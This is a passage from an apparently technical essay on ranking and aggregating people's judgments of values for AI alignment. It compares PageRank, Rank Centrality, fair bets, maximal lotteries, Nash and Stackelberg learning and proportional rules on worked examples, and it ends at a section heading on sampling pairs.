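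Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that wiser values would rise in the ranking as more people took part, and they tested this on the abortion question. They counted women who had considered an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered one, and these conversations produced 20 values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, appearing in 22% of the conversations. As the team added judgments from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

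The paper's abstract says that expert values often rise to the top, but the chart tracks only this one. About 47 of the 60 conversations led to other values, and the paper doesn't report how those ranked. How a single value's rank changes may also depend on the order in which the judgments arrived, because one new arrow from a highly ranked value can lift another value many places. If GPT-4 tended to write stories that moved towards autonomy, this value would have risen regardless of who held it.

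The result illustrates well how PageRank can differ from a vote count, but it is weak evidence that PageRank finds expertise. A stronger test would follow all 20 values and 20 from participants without the experience, and add the participants in many random orders. If PageRank does find expertise, the expert values should rise further than the others in most of those orders.

### PageRank on the four-value example

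With one unweighted arrow per majority, A points only to C, C only to B, and B only to A. D points to all three and receives no arrows. With d = 0.85, A, B and C tie at 0.32 and D scores 0.04.

Weighting each arrow by its majority margin breaks the tie, but only because of the margins on D's arrows. These have weights of 10 to A, 80 to B and 20 to C, so most of what D passes on goes to B. B comes first with 0.328, followed by A with 0.319 and C with 0.315. The margins inside the cycle have no effect because each value there has only one outgoing arrow, which carries everything that value passes on, whatever the arrow's weight. If C beat A by 90 points instead of 10, every score would stay the same.

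*Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) calls this property Edge Multiplication and illustrates it with tennis. Multiplying the top player's losses by 1,000 changes no player's score, so that player still ranks first despite now losing more often than anyone else.

The developer could instead keep the minority votes, so that B has an arrow to A with weight 60 and A has an arrow to B with weight 40. The scores are then 0.28 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.19 for D. A ranks first, as it does under Split Cycle and the other rules that chose it by majority comparisons, but for a different reason. B lost only 100 of its 300 judgments, fewer than any other value, but 60 of those losses were to A, so A receives 60% of the score that B passes on.

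If B's win over C grew from 70 votes to 90, three quarters of B's losses would be to A. With no damping, A's lead over B would then grow from 0.01 to 0.03, even though the only change was in B's favour.

### Taking losses into account

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives two sporting examples of PageRank distorting teams' relative strengths. In the first, a tournament of five teams, A beats B, C and D but loses to E, which loses its other matches. The random walker always moves from A to E, so without damping A and E tie for first place. In the second, three teams have true strengths in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. When every pair plays 15 times, undamped PageRank gets the order right but shrinks the ratio to 1.45 to 1.36 to 1. When the weakest team plays each of the others six times as often as they play each other, PageRank ranks it first.

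Moral graphs can have both problems. The 2023 graph had 100 arrows for 85 values, so many values probably had only one arrow leaving them, and a single arrow could move an obscure value close to the top of the ranking. Some pairs probably also had more votes than others, which would distort the scores if the developer weighted arrows by vote count.

Dividing each undamped score by the value's number of losses corrects this. In the four-value example, A has a score of 0.288 and 140 losses, while B has a score of 0.277 and 100 losses. After division and rescaling, B comes first with 0.38, followed by A with 0.28, C with 0.22 and D with 0.12.

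*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) computes these scores with a different walk. At each step, the walker picks one of the other values at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of people who judged it wiser than the current value. Otherwise, the walker stays put. The walker therefore stays longer at values that rarely lose. The chance of staying at each step is 67% at B, 53% at A, 48% at C and 32% at D.

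This walk recovers the true scores when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Let s(X) be e raised to X's Bradley-Terry score. Under the model, a share s(Y)/(s(X) + s(Y)) of people judge Y wiser than X. If the walker is at each value X with probability proportional to s(X), it moves from X to Y at a rate proportional to s(X) × s(Y)/(s(X) + s(Y)). Swapping X and Y leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the probabilities stay the same. Ordinary PageRank breaks this balance because it makes the walker leave every value at the same rate.

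In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as fitting Bradley-Terry directly, and its error shrank as each pair received more comparisons. The Borda count and several similar walks, including PageRank on vote shares without damping, still had some error however many comparisons each pair received.

Unlike those data, the four-value table doesn't follow the model. A direct Bradley-Terry fit, on the same scale, gives B 0.39, A 0.26, C 0.22 and D 0.13. Rank Centrality narrows B's lead over A but still ranks B above A, even though 60 people judged A wiser than B. It would rank B above A even if A had beaten C by 55 to 45 and become the Condorcet winner.

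The method can also produce misleading rankings when there is little data. In results from the 2002 NASCAR season, it put two drivers with high average finishes at the top, although each had entered only one race. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding one imaginary vote to each side of every pair that people compared. A vote of 5 to 0 then becomes 6 to 1, so the winner's share is 6 out of 7 instead of 100%.

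### Fair bets and the invariant method

The correction for losses is older than Rank Centrality. In the fair bets method, which Henry Daniels described in 1969, the loser of each comparison pays the winner an amount that depends only on the loser's rating. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) explains that the right ratings are the ones at which no value gains or loses money overall. With ratings of 0.280 for A, 0.377 for B, 0.220 for C and 0.123 for D, A collects 60 × 0.377 + 45 × 0.220 + 55 × 0.123 from its wins, or about 39.3. It pays 140 × 0.280 for its losses, which is the same amount apart from rounding. Fair bets and Rank Centrality give identical scores when every pair has the same number of judgments. Otherwise the scores can differ, because fair bets uses the raw counts and Rank Centrality uses each pair's shares.

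Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij studied the invariant method for ranking journals, which divides a journal's undamped PageRank score by the number of articles it publishes. Values have no obvious counterpart to an article count. The number of times people saw a card might work, but it would correct only for how often the card was shown, not for how often it lost.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* summarises Slutzki and Volij's argument that fair bets suits tournaments and undamped PageRank suits citations. Judgments about values are more like tournament matches than citations, because a judgment that X is wiser than Y counts against Y, while a citation doesn't count against the journal that makes it.

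If a developer reverses every arrow to look for the least wise value, fair bets ranks D least wise, then C, A and B, the exact reverse of its original order. Undamped PageRank on vote shares also ranks D least wise but puts A next, although A came first in the original direction. According to *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting*, reversing the arrows can fail to reverse the fair bets ranking on other data, so a developer should check this each time.

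An earlier method, by Wei and Kendall in the 1950s, starts with each value's number of wins, then repeatedly weights each win by the score of the beaten value, without dividing by losses. On the four-value table, it gives B 0.31, A 0.27, C 0.24 and D 0.18.

### What a cycle does to the walk

A random walk produces scores whether or not the majorities form a cycle, and the scores alone don't reveal whether there is one. For example, if B beats A with 57% of the votes, C with 63% and D with 75%, A beats C with 56% and D with 70%, and C beats D with 64%, the majorities form a clear order of B, A, C, D. Rank Centrality still gives A, B, C and D the same scores as in the four-value example, apart from rounding: 0.28, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.12.

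The cycle does affect the walker's movements. In the orderly table, the walker moves from A to B as often as from B to A. In the four-value example, it moves from B to A about twice as often as from A to B. A developer who publishes Rank Centrality scores could also publish these counts, since a large imbalance means the scores fit the votes badly.

With majority arrows, a cycle can also inflate scores. If no arrow leads out of the cycle, each value in it passes its score round and gets most of it back. With d at 0.85, each value in a three-value cycle like this scores 6.67 times the baseline, even if it has beaten nothing outside the cycle. An unbeaten value with one value below it scores only 1.85 times the baseline, and would need seven values directly below it to overtake those in the cycle. The scores for the 2023 graph avoided this inflation because they were computed without the cycle's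 arrows.

The problem goes away if people have compared every pair and one value beats all the others. Each of the other values then passes part of its score to the winner. A rival receives the same amounts, but only from the values it beats, so the winner has the highest score. If most pairs haven't been compared, the arrow that would carry score out of the cycle may be missing.

### Which axioms suit moral judgments

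In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) treat PageRank as a voting rule in which the pages are both the voters and the candidates. They prove that undamped PageRank is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, provided every page can be reached from every other by following links. In a moral graph, that condition means every value belongs to a cycle. The condition fails in any graph with an unbeaten value, so the theorem can't justify using PageRank to find the wisest value there.

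The axioms are still useful for judging the method. Isomorphism requires the ranking to stay the same when we rename the pages, which clearly suits values too. Collapsing requires that if two pages link to the same places but receive links from different ones, merging them doesn't change the order of the rest. This is sensible for near-copies of a value that people reach from different values, but it doesn't help much if the same values have arrows to both copies.

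Under vote by committee, a page can link instead to a group of new pages that all link to its original targets, and the ranking doesn't change. For values, this is like splitting one step of moral learning into two. That seems harmless if everyone agrees with both steps, but a chain of two 60% majorities is weaker evidence than a single 60% majority.

The self-edge axiom, under which a page should rise if it links to itself, suits moral judgments badly. Altman and Tennenholtz add that a new page linked to and from the original could play the same role as the self-link. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of A to the majority graph, and people's votes between the two split, so arrows run in both directions. Without damping, A's score becomes twice that of B or C. Adding a reworded card would therefore break the tie and give participants an easy way to promote a value.

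The proxy axiom is also hard to justify. Suppose several equally ranked pages link only to one intermediary, which links to the same number of other pages. It lets us remove the intermediary and link the pages one to one. This treats importance as a fixed quantity that a page divides among its links. But the judgment that curiosity is wiser than discipline doesn't become weaker when people also judge patience wiser than discipline.

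Was and Skibski's six axioms describe PageRank with damping and apply to any graph. Edge Deletion fits moral judgments well, because it says that removing an arrow can affect only values reachable from the arrow's start. Edge Multiplication stops a web page from gaining influence by repeating its links, which take no effort to add. It is a poor fit for a moral graph, where repeated arrows are different people's judgments, because it ignores how many arrows leave a value, and that number is evidence that the value is unwise.

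A different network rule wouldn't remove every conflict. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) prove that no general rule can satisfy two further requirements together. Roughly, these are that a page with more or higher-ranked supporters should rank higher, and that the order of two pages should depend only on how their supporters rank. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but applies when the voters are also the candidates.

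### Checking the scores

A developer who uses PageRank should first vary the damping factor, d, which the 2024 paper doesn't state. *PureRank* (2025) says the usual 0.85 is debated and that 0.5 or 0.6 may suit sports leagues better. It also cites worst-case networks in which changing d can put the leading values in every possible order. When d is small, long chains hardly count, and the ranking is close to one based on the number of incoming arrows. When d is near 1, closed cycles absorb the score, and *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) warns that the scores of many important points then fall to zero. In the four-value example with vote shares, A comes first when d is above about 0.17, and B comes first below that.

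The choice of arrows matters more here than the damping factor.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, equal majority arrows | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| PageRank, arrows weighted by margin | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| PageRank, vote shares in both directions | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The three PageRank rows use a damping factor of 0.85. If a developer has votes on most pairs, Rank Centrality is a better choice than PageRank because it counts losses, but it shares Bradley-Terry's assumption of a single scale. The case for PageRank is stronger when the developer kept only the arrows and not the vote counts. It then makes sense to delete each arrow in turn and see whether the winner changes, since a single mistaken arrow can pass on all of a value's influence.

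The developer should also look for cycles before running any walk and report the values in them as a group. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) describes an extension of fair bets that does something similar. In its example, one item that no other can defeat comes first, and the remaining four form a block below it. Applying this extension to the majority arrows of the four-value example puts the top cycle above D. The developer can then publish the scores within the group, the method that produced them, and the 55 to 45 vote for C over A.

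## Returning more than one value: lotteries, sets and separate models

When values A, B and C form a cycle, a developer can train the model to act on A in some conversations and on B or C in others, instead of picking one. The developer can make the choice for each conversation at random or leave it to the model, the user or the user's group. Each option reduces consistency (users with the same problem get the same advice) or legitimacy (whoever chooses the value has a good claim to do so).

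### Maximal lotteries

The best-known way to use chance comes from the game behind the bipartisan set, in which two players each secretly name a value. In this version, the player whose value wins collects its majority margin from the other, so naming A against B earns 20 points. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming the values that no opponent can expect to beat. If p(X) is the probability of naming X, and m(X, Y) is X's margin over Y, negative when X loses, then for every value Y

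sum over X of p(X) × m(X, Y) ≥ 0

We can solve the four-value example by hand. D loses to everything, so we start by leaving it out. By symmetry, the lottery breaks even against itself. Since it can't lose to any value on average, it must also break even against each value it contains:

- Against A, it gains 10 points when it names C and loses 20 when it names B, so p(C) is twice p(B).
- Against B, it gains 20 points when it names A and loses 40 when it names C, so p(A) is twice p(C).
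- Against C, it gains 40 points when it names B and loses 10 when it names A, so p(A) is four times p(B).

The probabilities are therefore 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C. This lottery gains about 23 points on average against D, so D's probability stays at zero.

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, because a player who names it never loses. Adding an exact copy of a card doesn't change the other cards' probabilities. If the pool held a second card that everyone ranks next to A, the two would share A's 4/7, and B and C would keep their probabilities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that only maximal lotteries have a strong form of this property and also guarantee that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the merged group chooses it too. No deterministic rule has both properties.

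Near-copies are less safe because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can change the lottery however close they are to the original. For example, if X and Y tie, any split of the probability between them is a maximal lottery. Adding a rewording of X that ties with X and beats Y by 51 to 49 forces Y's probability to zero.

An option's probability can also rise when it loses votes. If support for A over B falls from 60 to 54, A's probability rises from 0.57 to 0.69. In the lottery, A's lead over B has to offset C's large loss to B. When that lead shrinks, C must be chosen less often, so its probability falls from 0.29 to 0.14, and A and B divide the difference in their old ratio of four to one.

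Adding a value to the pool can help another value that beats it. If nobody had written card B, C would beat both A and D and get all the probability. Adding B raises A's probability from zero to 4/7. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a similar proof with three options, in which one option's probability rises from zero to a third. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, report that adding an irrelevant option made no difference in their experiment, but their simulated population had a Condorcet winner before and after the addition.

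Small changes in who takes part can also shift the lottery, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that this can happen even when every majority keeps its direction. In the four-value example, A's probability is 44% if C gets 65 votes against A, 65% if C gets 51, and 100% if C gets 49. Sampling error alone leaves all three results possible. The paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result across a range of plausible mixes of people.

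### Nash learning from human feedback

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list in a table. Nash learning from human feedback plays the same game between whole models. Let P(π beats π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from model π to one from model π′. The developer looks for the model with the best result against its toughest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

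The solution wins at least half the time against any rival. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that it is a maximal lottery over answers if indifferent people pick each answer equally often and nothing else restricts the model.

Developers train such a model by self-play. They first use human comparisons to train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. The chatbot then writes several answers to the same question, and training raises the probability of those that beat its other answers. If the chatbot mostly acts on A, answers based on C win, so it moves towards C, then towards B and back to A. Some algorithms therefore guarantee the right probabilities only as an average over training. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) cites newer algorithms that guarantee them for the final model. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving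 far from its original behaviour, which pulls the probabilities away from the pure lottery.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used 2,048 simulated comparisons from a population whose colour preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle. The self-play model answered red, green and blue about a third of the time each. A model trained on Bradley-Terry scores always answered green, an arbitrary choice. One-word answers are an easy case because, with longer answers, the developer would have to check which value each one reflects. For a list of 85 cards, it would be simpler to calculate the lottery from the votes and put the drawn value in the chatbot's instructions.

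### How much users could lose

Comparisons show which of two answers a person prefers but not by how much, so any method can serve people poorly on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large the loss could be. They assume that each answer gives each person a utility between 0 and 1, and that each person's votes follow a Bradley-Terry curve in their utilities. A number η sets how reliable the votes are. When η is 5, someone with utility 1 for one answer and 0 for another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The developer has unlimited votes, but each person may judge only one pair.

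Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. For Nash learning it is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

When η is 5, this comes to 2.5, so users get at least 39% of the best achievable average. The proven limit for Bradley-Terry scores is the square of this figure, 6.4, which guarantees only 16%. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results by saying that when η is large, the worst case is about η/2 for Nash learning and at least about η for Bradley-Terry, and that no method given one comparison per person can do better than Nash learning.

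An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people get 1 from answer X and 0 from every other answer, while 80% get 0 from X and 0.1 from every other answer. When η is 5, the minority almost always vote for X, and the majority care so little that they vote for it 38% of the time. X then gets half the votes against every other answer, and the others also tie with one another. The votes therefore don't distinguish X from the other answers, even though X gives people 0.20 on average and the others give 0.08.

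The gap between the methods widens when the developer keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot almost never gives. Bradley-Terry fits those comparisons well but may misorder the two answers that the chatbot actually chooses between. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its bound on distortion relative to the best model that stays equally close to the original.

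These bounds are a good argument for Nash learning when the votes measure how well answers serve users, but a weaker one for applying it to a moral graph. Someone who judges that a person with curiosity no longer needs discipline isn't reporting a difference in utility, and a high average utility wouldn't show that the chatbot acts on the wiser value.

### Answering in turns

Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers may be undesirable where people need consistency. Their Stackelberg learning trains a chatbot in two roles. The Leader answers first, and the Follower sees that answer and gives the one most likely to beat it. The Leader therefore chooses the answer that does best against its strongest rival. In the four-value example that is A, because at most 55 people judge any other value wiser than A, while the maximum is 60 for B, 70 for C and 90 for D.

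Every user hears A first. A user who keeps asking for another answer gets C, then B, then A again. The first three answers include all of A, B and C, whereas three independent draws from the maximal lottery would do so only 14% of the time.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model based on human ratings, and used the same preference model to judge the results. The Leader's answers tied with those of a model trained by Nash learning. The Follower's answers beat the Leader's in 60.5% of comparisons and the Nash model's in 59.4%. In a test with a larger model, the Follower scored 44.6% on a benchmark that approximates human preferences, compared with 35.0% for the Leader, but it complied with checkable instructions less often (61.9% against 71.7%).

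The prompt for the Follower is "Improve the previous answer!", which is misleading when the values form a cycle. A majority prefers each new answer to the last, but the third request returns the user to the original answer, A. The chatbot should present C and B as alternatives to A, not as improvements on it.

### Giving each group its share

A maximal lottery can give a low probability to a value that many people rank first. Of the 100 consistent people who could have produced the four-value table, 40 rank B first, but the lottery gives B a probability of only 14%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each value a probability proportional to its worst result. A's worst result is 45 votes, against C. At most 45 people can rank A first, since the other 55 put C above it. The worst results of the four values add up to 125, so A gets 45/125, or 36%.

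| Value | People who rank it first | Maximal lottery | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 57% | 36% |
| B | 40% | 14% | 32% |
| C | 30% | 29% | 24% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 8% |

This rule guarantees each value at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of its share of first choices, and B and C get exactly that. Pairwise votes don't contain enough information for perfect proportionality, because the earlier mixture in which 45 people rank A first produces the same pairwise votes on A, B and C.

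Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The films it picked beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for both Bradley-Terry scores and Nash learning. But the rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave some people's favourite films no share at all.

They also prove that no method can guarantee every group a share and also give all the probability to a Condorcet winner. This makes the rule a poor fit for judgments of wisdom, because a chatbot would act on D in one conversation out of twelve even though 90 of 100 people judged B wiser. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable setting that moves probability towards the value whose worst result is best, here A, but makes the rule less proportional.

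### Whether a lottery can give moral guidance

The main argument for a lottery is that no side in the cycle always loses. If the developer trains only on A, C never guides a conversation, even though 55 people judged it wiser. Under the maximal lottery, C guides two conversations in seven. Brandl and colleagues point out that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and considered this democratic. They also argue that maximal lotteries use chance sparingly. No chance is involved when there is a Condorcet winner, and in simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen.

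They add that lotteries are easier to accept when the group decides often and the stakes are low, as when colleagues choose where to have lunch. A chatbot answers the same kind of question millions of times, which seems to meet the first condition, but mostly for the developer. A woman deciding about an abortion may ask once, and it doesn't help her that other women's answers will balance hers.

Two users with the same problem could also get different advice. Independent draws for them would differ 57% of the time under the maximal lottery and 70% of the time under the proportional rule. Nothing about the users' situations would explain the difference. A's probability of 4/7 under the maximal lottery depends on B's lead over C, so it isn't the share of people who support A.

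The developer could draw a value once per user and keep the result, so that nobody gets contradictory advice on different days. Different users could still get different advice. Drawing once for each version of the model would treat all users alike, but then one side loses for as long as that version is in use.

A lottery suits a conflict of interests better than a question about wisdom. Brandl and colleagues note that its probabilities can also stand for shares of time or money. In the drought example, the three groups are equal in size, so the maximal lottery gives each value a third. The district could start from those shares when dividing the water. If people are trying to find the wisest value, equal shares are harder to justify, because some people would get worse advice based on a less wise value.

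### Letting the model choose

The developer can give the chatbot the cards for A, B and C and tell it to use whichever fits the conversation. This works well if the cycle arose because people imagined different circumstances, as in the example of the user with or without savings. Users in the same situation should get the same advice, for a reason the chatbot can state.

The chatbot's choice of value may depend on the wording of a request as well as the situation. Like the models that Chawla and colleagues tested, the chatbot may mix several orders. If small changes in wording move it from one order to another, the result is a hidden lottery with probabilities that nobody chose. The developer can test for this by rewording the same request many times and recording which value the chatbot uses.

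This option also weakens the public's role, because participants chose the set but the company that trained the chatbot shapes every choice within it. To restore some of that role, the company could publish the reasons the chatbot gives and ask new participants whether they agree with its choice in a sample of conversations.

### Showing the user several answers

Alternatively, the chatbot can give two or three answers, each based on a different value, and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng prove that a chatbot that gives k answers can guarantee that at least k/(k + 1) of users will like one of them at least as much as any rival's single answer. That is two thirds of users for two answers and three quarters for three.

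Their proof uses a game in which k + 1 copies of a model each give one answer and the user picks a favourite. By symmetry, each copy wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and in equilibrium no copy can do better by changing its answers. The other k copies together therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival.

Drawing several answers from a model trained by Nash learning may not achieve this. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, that model always answers X, so the other 49% never see the answer they prefer.

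In the four-value example, showing both A and B does better than the general guarantee. Only 30 people judge C wiser than B, and only 10 judge D wiser than B, so at most 30 can judge C wiser than both A and B, and at most 10 can judge D wiser than both. Whether the alternative is C or D, at least 70% of people would find A or B at least as wise.

Showing the user both answers is consistent, because every user with the same problem sees the same pair, and legitimate, because the user decides. For personal advice, it seems the best way to handle a cycle that remains after all the checks. But users may choose the more flattering answer over the wiser one, and someone in distress may not want to compare two philosophies. The user also has no special claim to decide when the choice mainly affects others. A chatbot carrying out a long task alone can't stop to ask the user at every step.

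### Separate models for groups

If groups of people hold different but consistent orders, the developer can train a separate model for each group without any cycle to resolve. Klingefjord and colleagues suggested this as one of their fallbacks. It would have suited the participant who wanted the "Religious Adherence" card to apply only to fellow Christians.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example in favor of answering each group separately. Half of the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two answers and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any single lottery over the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5, but a chatbot that knows each user's group can give everyone 1.

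Real groups overlap, since a person may be young, religious and a parent. K groups can form 2^K combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model that takes a user's memberships into account and has a Nash-style guarantee for every group. The method needs few extra comparisons when groups are added, but many when groups are small. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the best single lottery was on average 1.08 times as good as their method's result and 1.28 times as good as the result of ordinary Nash learning.

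The developer still has to decide which groups count, and can't guarantee much for a group that nobody listed. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids group labels by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the votes. Users can then pick the model closest to their own view, which is easier to defend than assigning them a moral outlook because of their age or religion.

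Users with the same problem again get different advice, but now they can see why. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. This would be a serious loss for a moral graph, since a parent whose group favours discipline might never hear why other parents came to prefer curiosity. The developer could reduce this loss by having each model mention other groups' leading values and the reasons people gave for them.

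## Working with missing comparisons

All these rules work best on a full table of votes, but in a real moral graph almost all pairs of values have no arrow between them. The 85 values in the 2023 trial make 3,570 pairs, so its 100 arrows connect at most 2.8% of them. Coverage, the share of all possible pairs that enough people compared for the result to count, is even lower within any one context, because the arrows are split among several contexts.

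Thirty answers on every pair would mean 107,100 answers, or 35,700 people judging three stories each. Even then the estimates would be rough. If thirty people split evenly, the 95% interval runs from 32% to 68%.

The comparisons are also not missing at random. The software probably showed pairs near popular values more often. Klingefjord and colleagues added cards to the pool during the interviews, so some came too late to get many votes. A card that first appeared with the 400th of 500 participants, for example, could receive votes only from the last 100.

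### Scores from an incomplete table

Some sets of judgments have no single best set of Bradley-Terry scores. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains a condition, given by Lester Ford in 1957, that rules this out. For every way of dividing the values into two groups, each group must have won at least one judgment against the other. If nobody compared the groups, the judgments give no basis for ranking one against the other. If one group won every judgment between them, raising all its scores always improves the fit, so no set of scores fits best.

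Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, all five people who compared B with C judged B wiser, and nobody compared A with C. C has never won, so the condition fails. If B's score is 1 point above C's, those five votes have a 21% chance under the model. A gap of 3 raises this to 78%, a gap of 5 raises it to 97%, and a larger gap always raises it further. The votes still support a 60% estimate for A over B. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a graph-based procedure for analysing such data in full.

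*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that a developer can check Ford's condition only after the votes are in. Small samples often break it. For example, a value that 70% of people judge wiser than its rivals will win all of its first five judgments about one time in six. The condition is even harder to meet if the developer kept only the majority arrows, because it then requires every value to belong to a cycle, so a moral graph without cycles would never have finite scores.

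The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about the scores that the developer makes before seeing any votes. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) assumes that a value's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This has the same effect as giving each value one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a score of 0. In the example, A then scores 0.85, B 0.46 and C −1.48, and the model predicts that 87% of people would judge B wiser than C.

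The prior makes the scores finite but doesn't replace the missing evidence. A value that nobody has compared with anything scores 0, which puts it above C. If a new value won a single judgment against A and had no other votes, it would come first. A developer who uses a prior should publish the number of votes behind each score and leave out values with very few votes.

PageRank has a different weakness. It favours values that the software showed more often. Suppose X and Y are equally wise, and either would beat any of ten lesser values. The software compares X with eight of the ten and Y with the other two. If those are the only arrows and the damping factor is 0.85, X scores 1 + 8 × 0.85 = 7.8 times the baseline and Y scores only 2.7 times, because the software compared Y with fewer values.

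### Filling gaps by transitivity

Suppose nobody in the four-value example had compared A with C or D. The remaining majorities put A above B, B above both C and D, and C above D, which fits the order A, B, C, D. Bradley-Terry has finite scores here because every compared pair has votes on both sides. It ranks A first and predicts that 82% of people would judge A wiser than C and 89% would judge it wiser than D. In the full table, the figures are 45% and 55%.

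The model gets these predictions by chaining A's lead over B to B's leads over C and D. Beaudoin and Swartz, in *A Computationally Intensive Ranking System for Paired Comparison Data*, also use indirect comparisons when direct ones are missing or unclear. This may work well for basketball teams, one of their applications, but in a moral graph it assumes that judgments are transitive, which a cycle would disprove. If the developer infers that A is wiser than C because A is judged wiser than B and B wiser than C, the cycle among the three can never appear, even if people would judge C wiser than A. An order that the developer completed this way is therefore not evidence that people's judgments are transitive.

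### Possible and necessary winners

A more cautious approach considers every completion, meaning every way of filling in all the missing comparisons. A possible winner is a value that the aggregation rule chooses in at least one completion, and a necessary winner is one it chooses in all of them. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) credits Konczak and Lang with introducing both ideas in 2005.

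With the same two pairs missing, A is the only possible Condorcet winner, since every other value has already lost to something. But A isn't a necessary one, because it could still lose to C or D. The Copeland rule, which counts wins, leaves more open:

| Results of the missing pairs | Copeland winners |
|---|---|
| A beats C and D | A |
| A beats C, D beats A | A and B |
| C beats A, A beats D | A, B and C |
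| C and D both beat A | B and C |

A, B and C are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. D can't win in any completion. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026) calls such an option a necessary loser.

Split Cycle leaves only A and B as possible winners. A wins if fewer than 60 out of 100 people judge C wiser than A, and fewer than 60 judge D wiser than A. If either number is above 60, A's majority over B becomes the smallest in a cycle and B wins. The developer can therefore drop C and D before collecting more votes, but can't yet choose between A and B.

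If the same 100 people answered every question consistently, the existing votes narrow the possibilities further. By the triangle inequality, at least 50 people must judge A wiser than D, so D can't beat A. At least 30 must judge A wiser than C, so C could get up to 70 votes against A. Only the comparison of A with C can change the winner. This argument assumes that each person's judgments are transitive, but doesn't require the majorities to be.

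Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*, distinguish filling in missing majorities from filling in individual people's rankings. Filling in majorities allows some completions that no set of consistent people could produce, so it gives at least as many possible winners and no more necessary ones. It is also easier to compute. They show that a program can quickly find both kinds of winner for the Copeland rule, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Borda score, though the task is hard for ranked pairs. For many rules, the same task is hard when the program has to fill in individual rankings.

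The 2023 graph is so sparse that its list of possible winners would be very long. With 85 values, losses alone eliminate a value under the Copeland rule only once it has lost 43 of its 84 comparisons. It can then have at most 41 wins, and since the average is 42 wins, some other value must have more. At thirty answers per pair, those 43 losses require 1,290 answers, nearly as many as the whole trial could have collected. The average value in the graph had only about one arrow leading to a wiser value. The graph's ranking therefore depends far more on how PageRank handles missing comparisons than on comparisons that determine which values can win.

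### Choosing the next pair

If the developer can add questions while the study is running, the best pair to ask about is the one whose result is most likely to change the winner. In the example, that pair is A and C, and more votes on B and D would be wasted. For larger graphs, the developer can simulate many plausible sets of results for the missing pairs, apply the rule to each set, and see which pair's result most often determines the winner. The algorithm in Flanigan and Si's simulations chose questions similarly, asking the one on which the still plausible estimates disagreed most.

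Choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), seeing every pair of K items at least once by random sampling takes a number of comparisons proportional to K² log K. Methods that choose each comparison based on earlier results can rank the items with about K log K comparisons. For 85 values, random sampling would take about 31,000 answers to cover every pair at least once. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 468 pairs, or 14,040 answers at thirty per pair.

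But sorting reduces the number of comparisons by assuming transitivity. Once A ranks above B and B above C, a sorting algorithm skips the comparison between A and C. According to the paper, such methods also need results immediately and fail when preferences are noisy or intransitive. A developer could sort to find the leading values, then use the remaining votes to compare every pair among them, including pairs whose order seems obvious.

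### A fair sample of pairs and people

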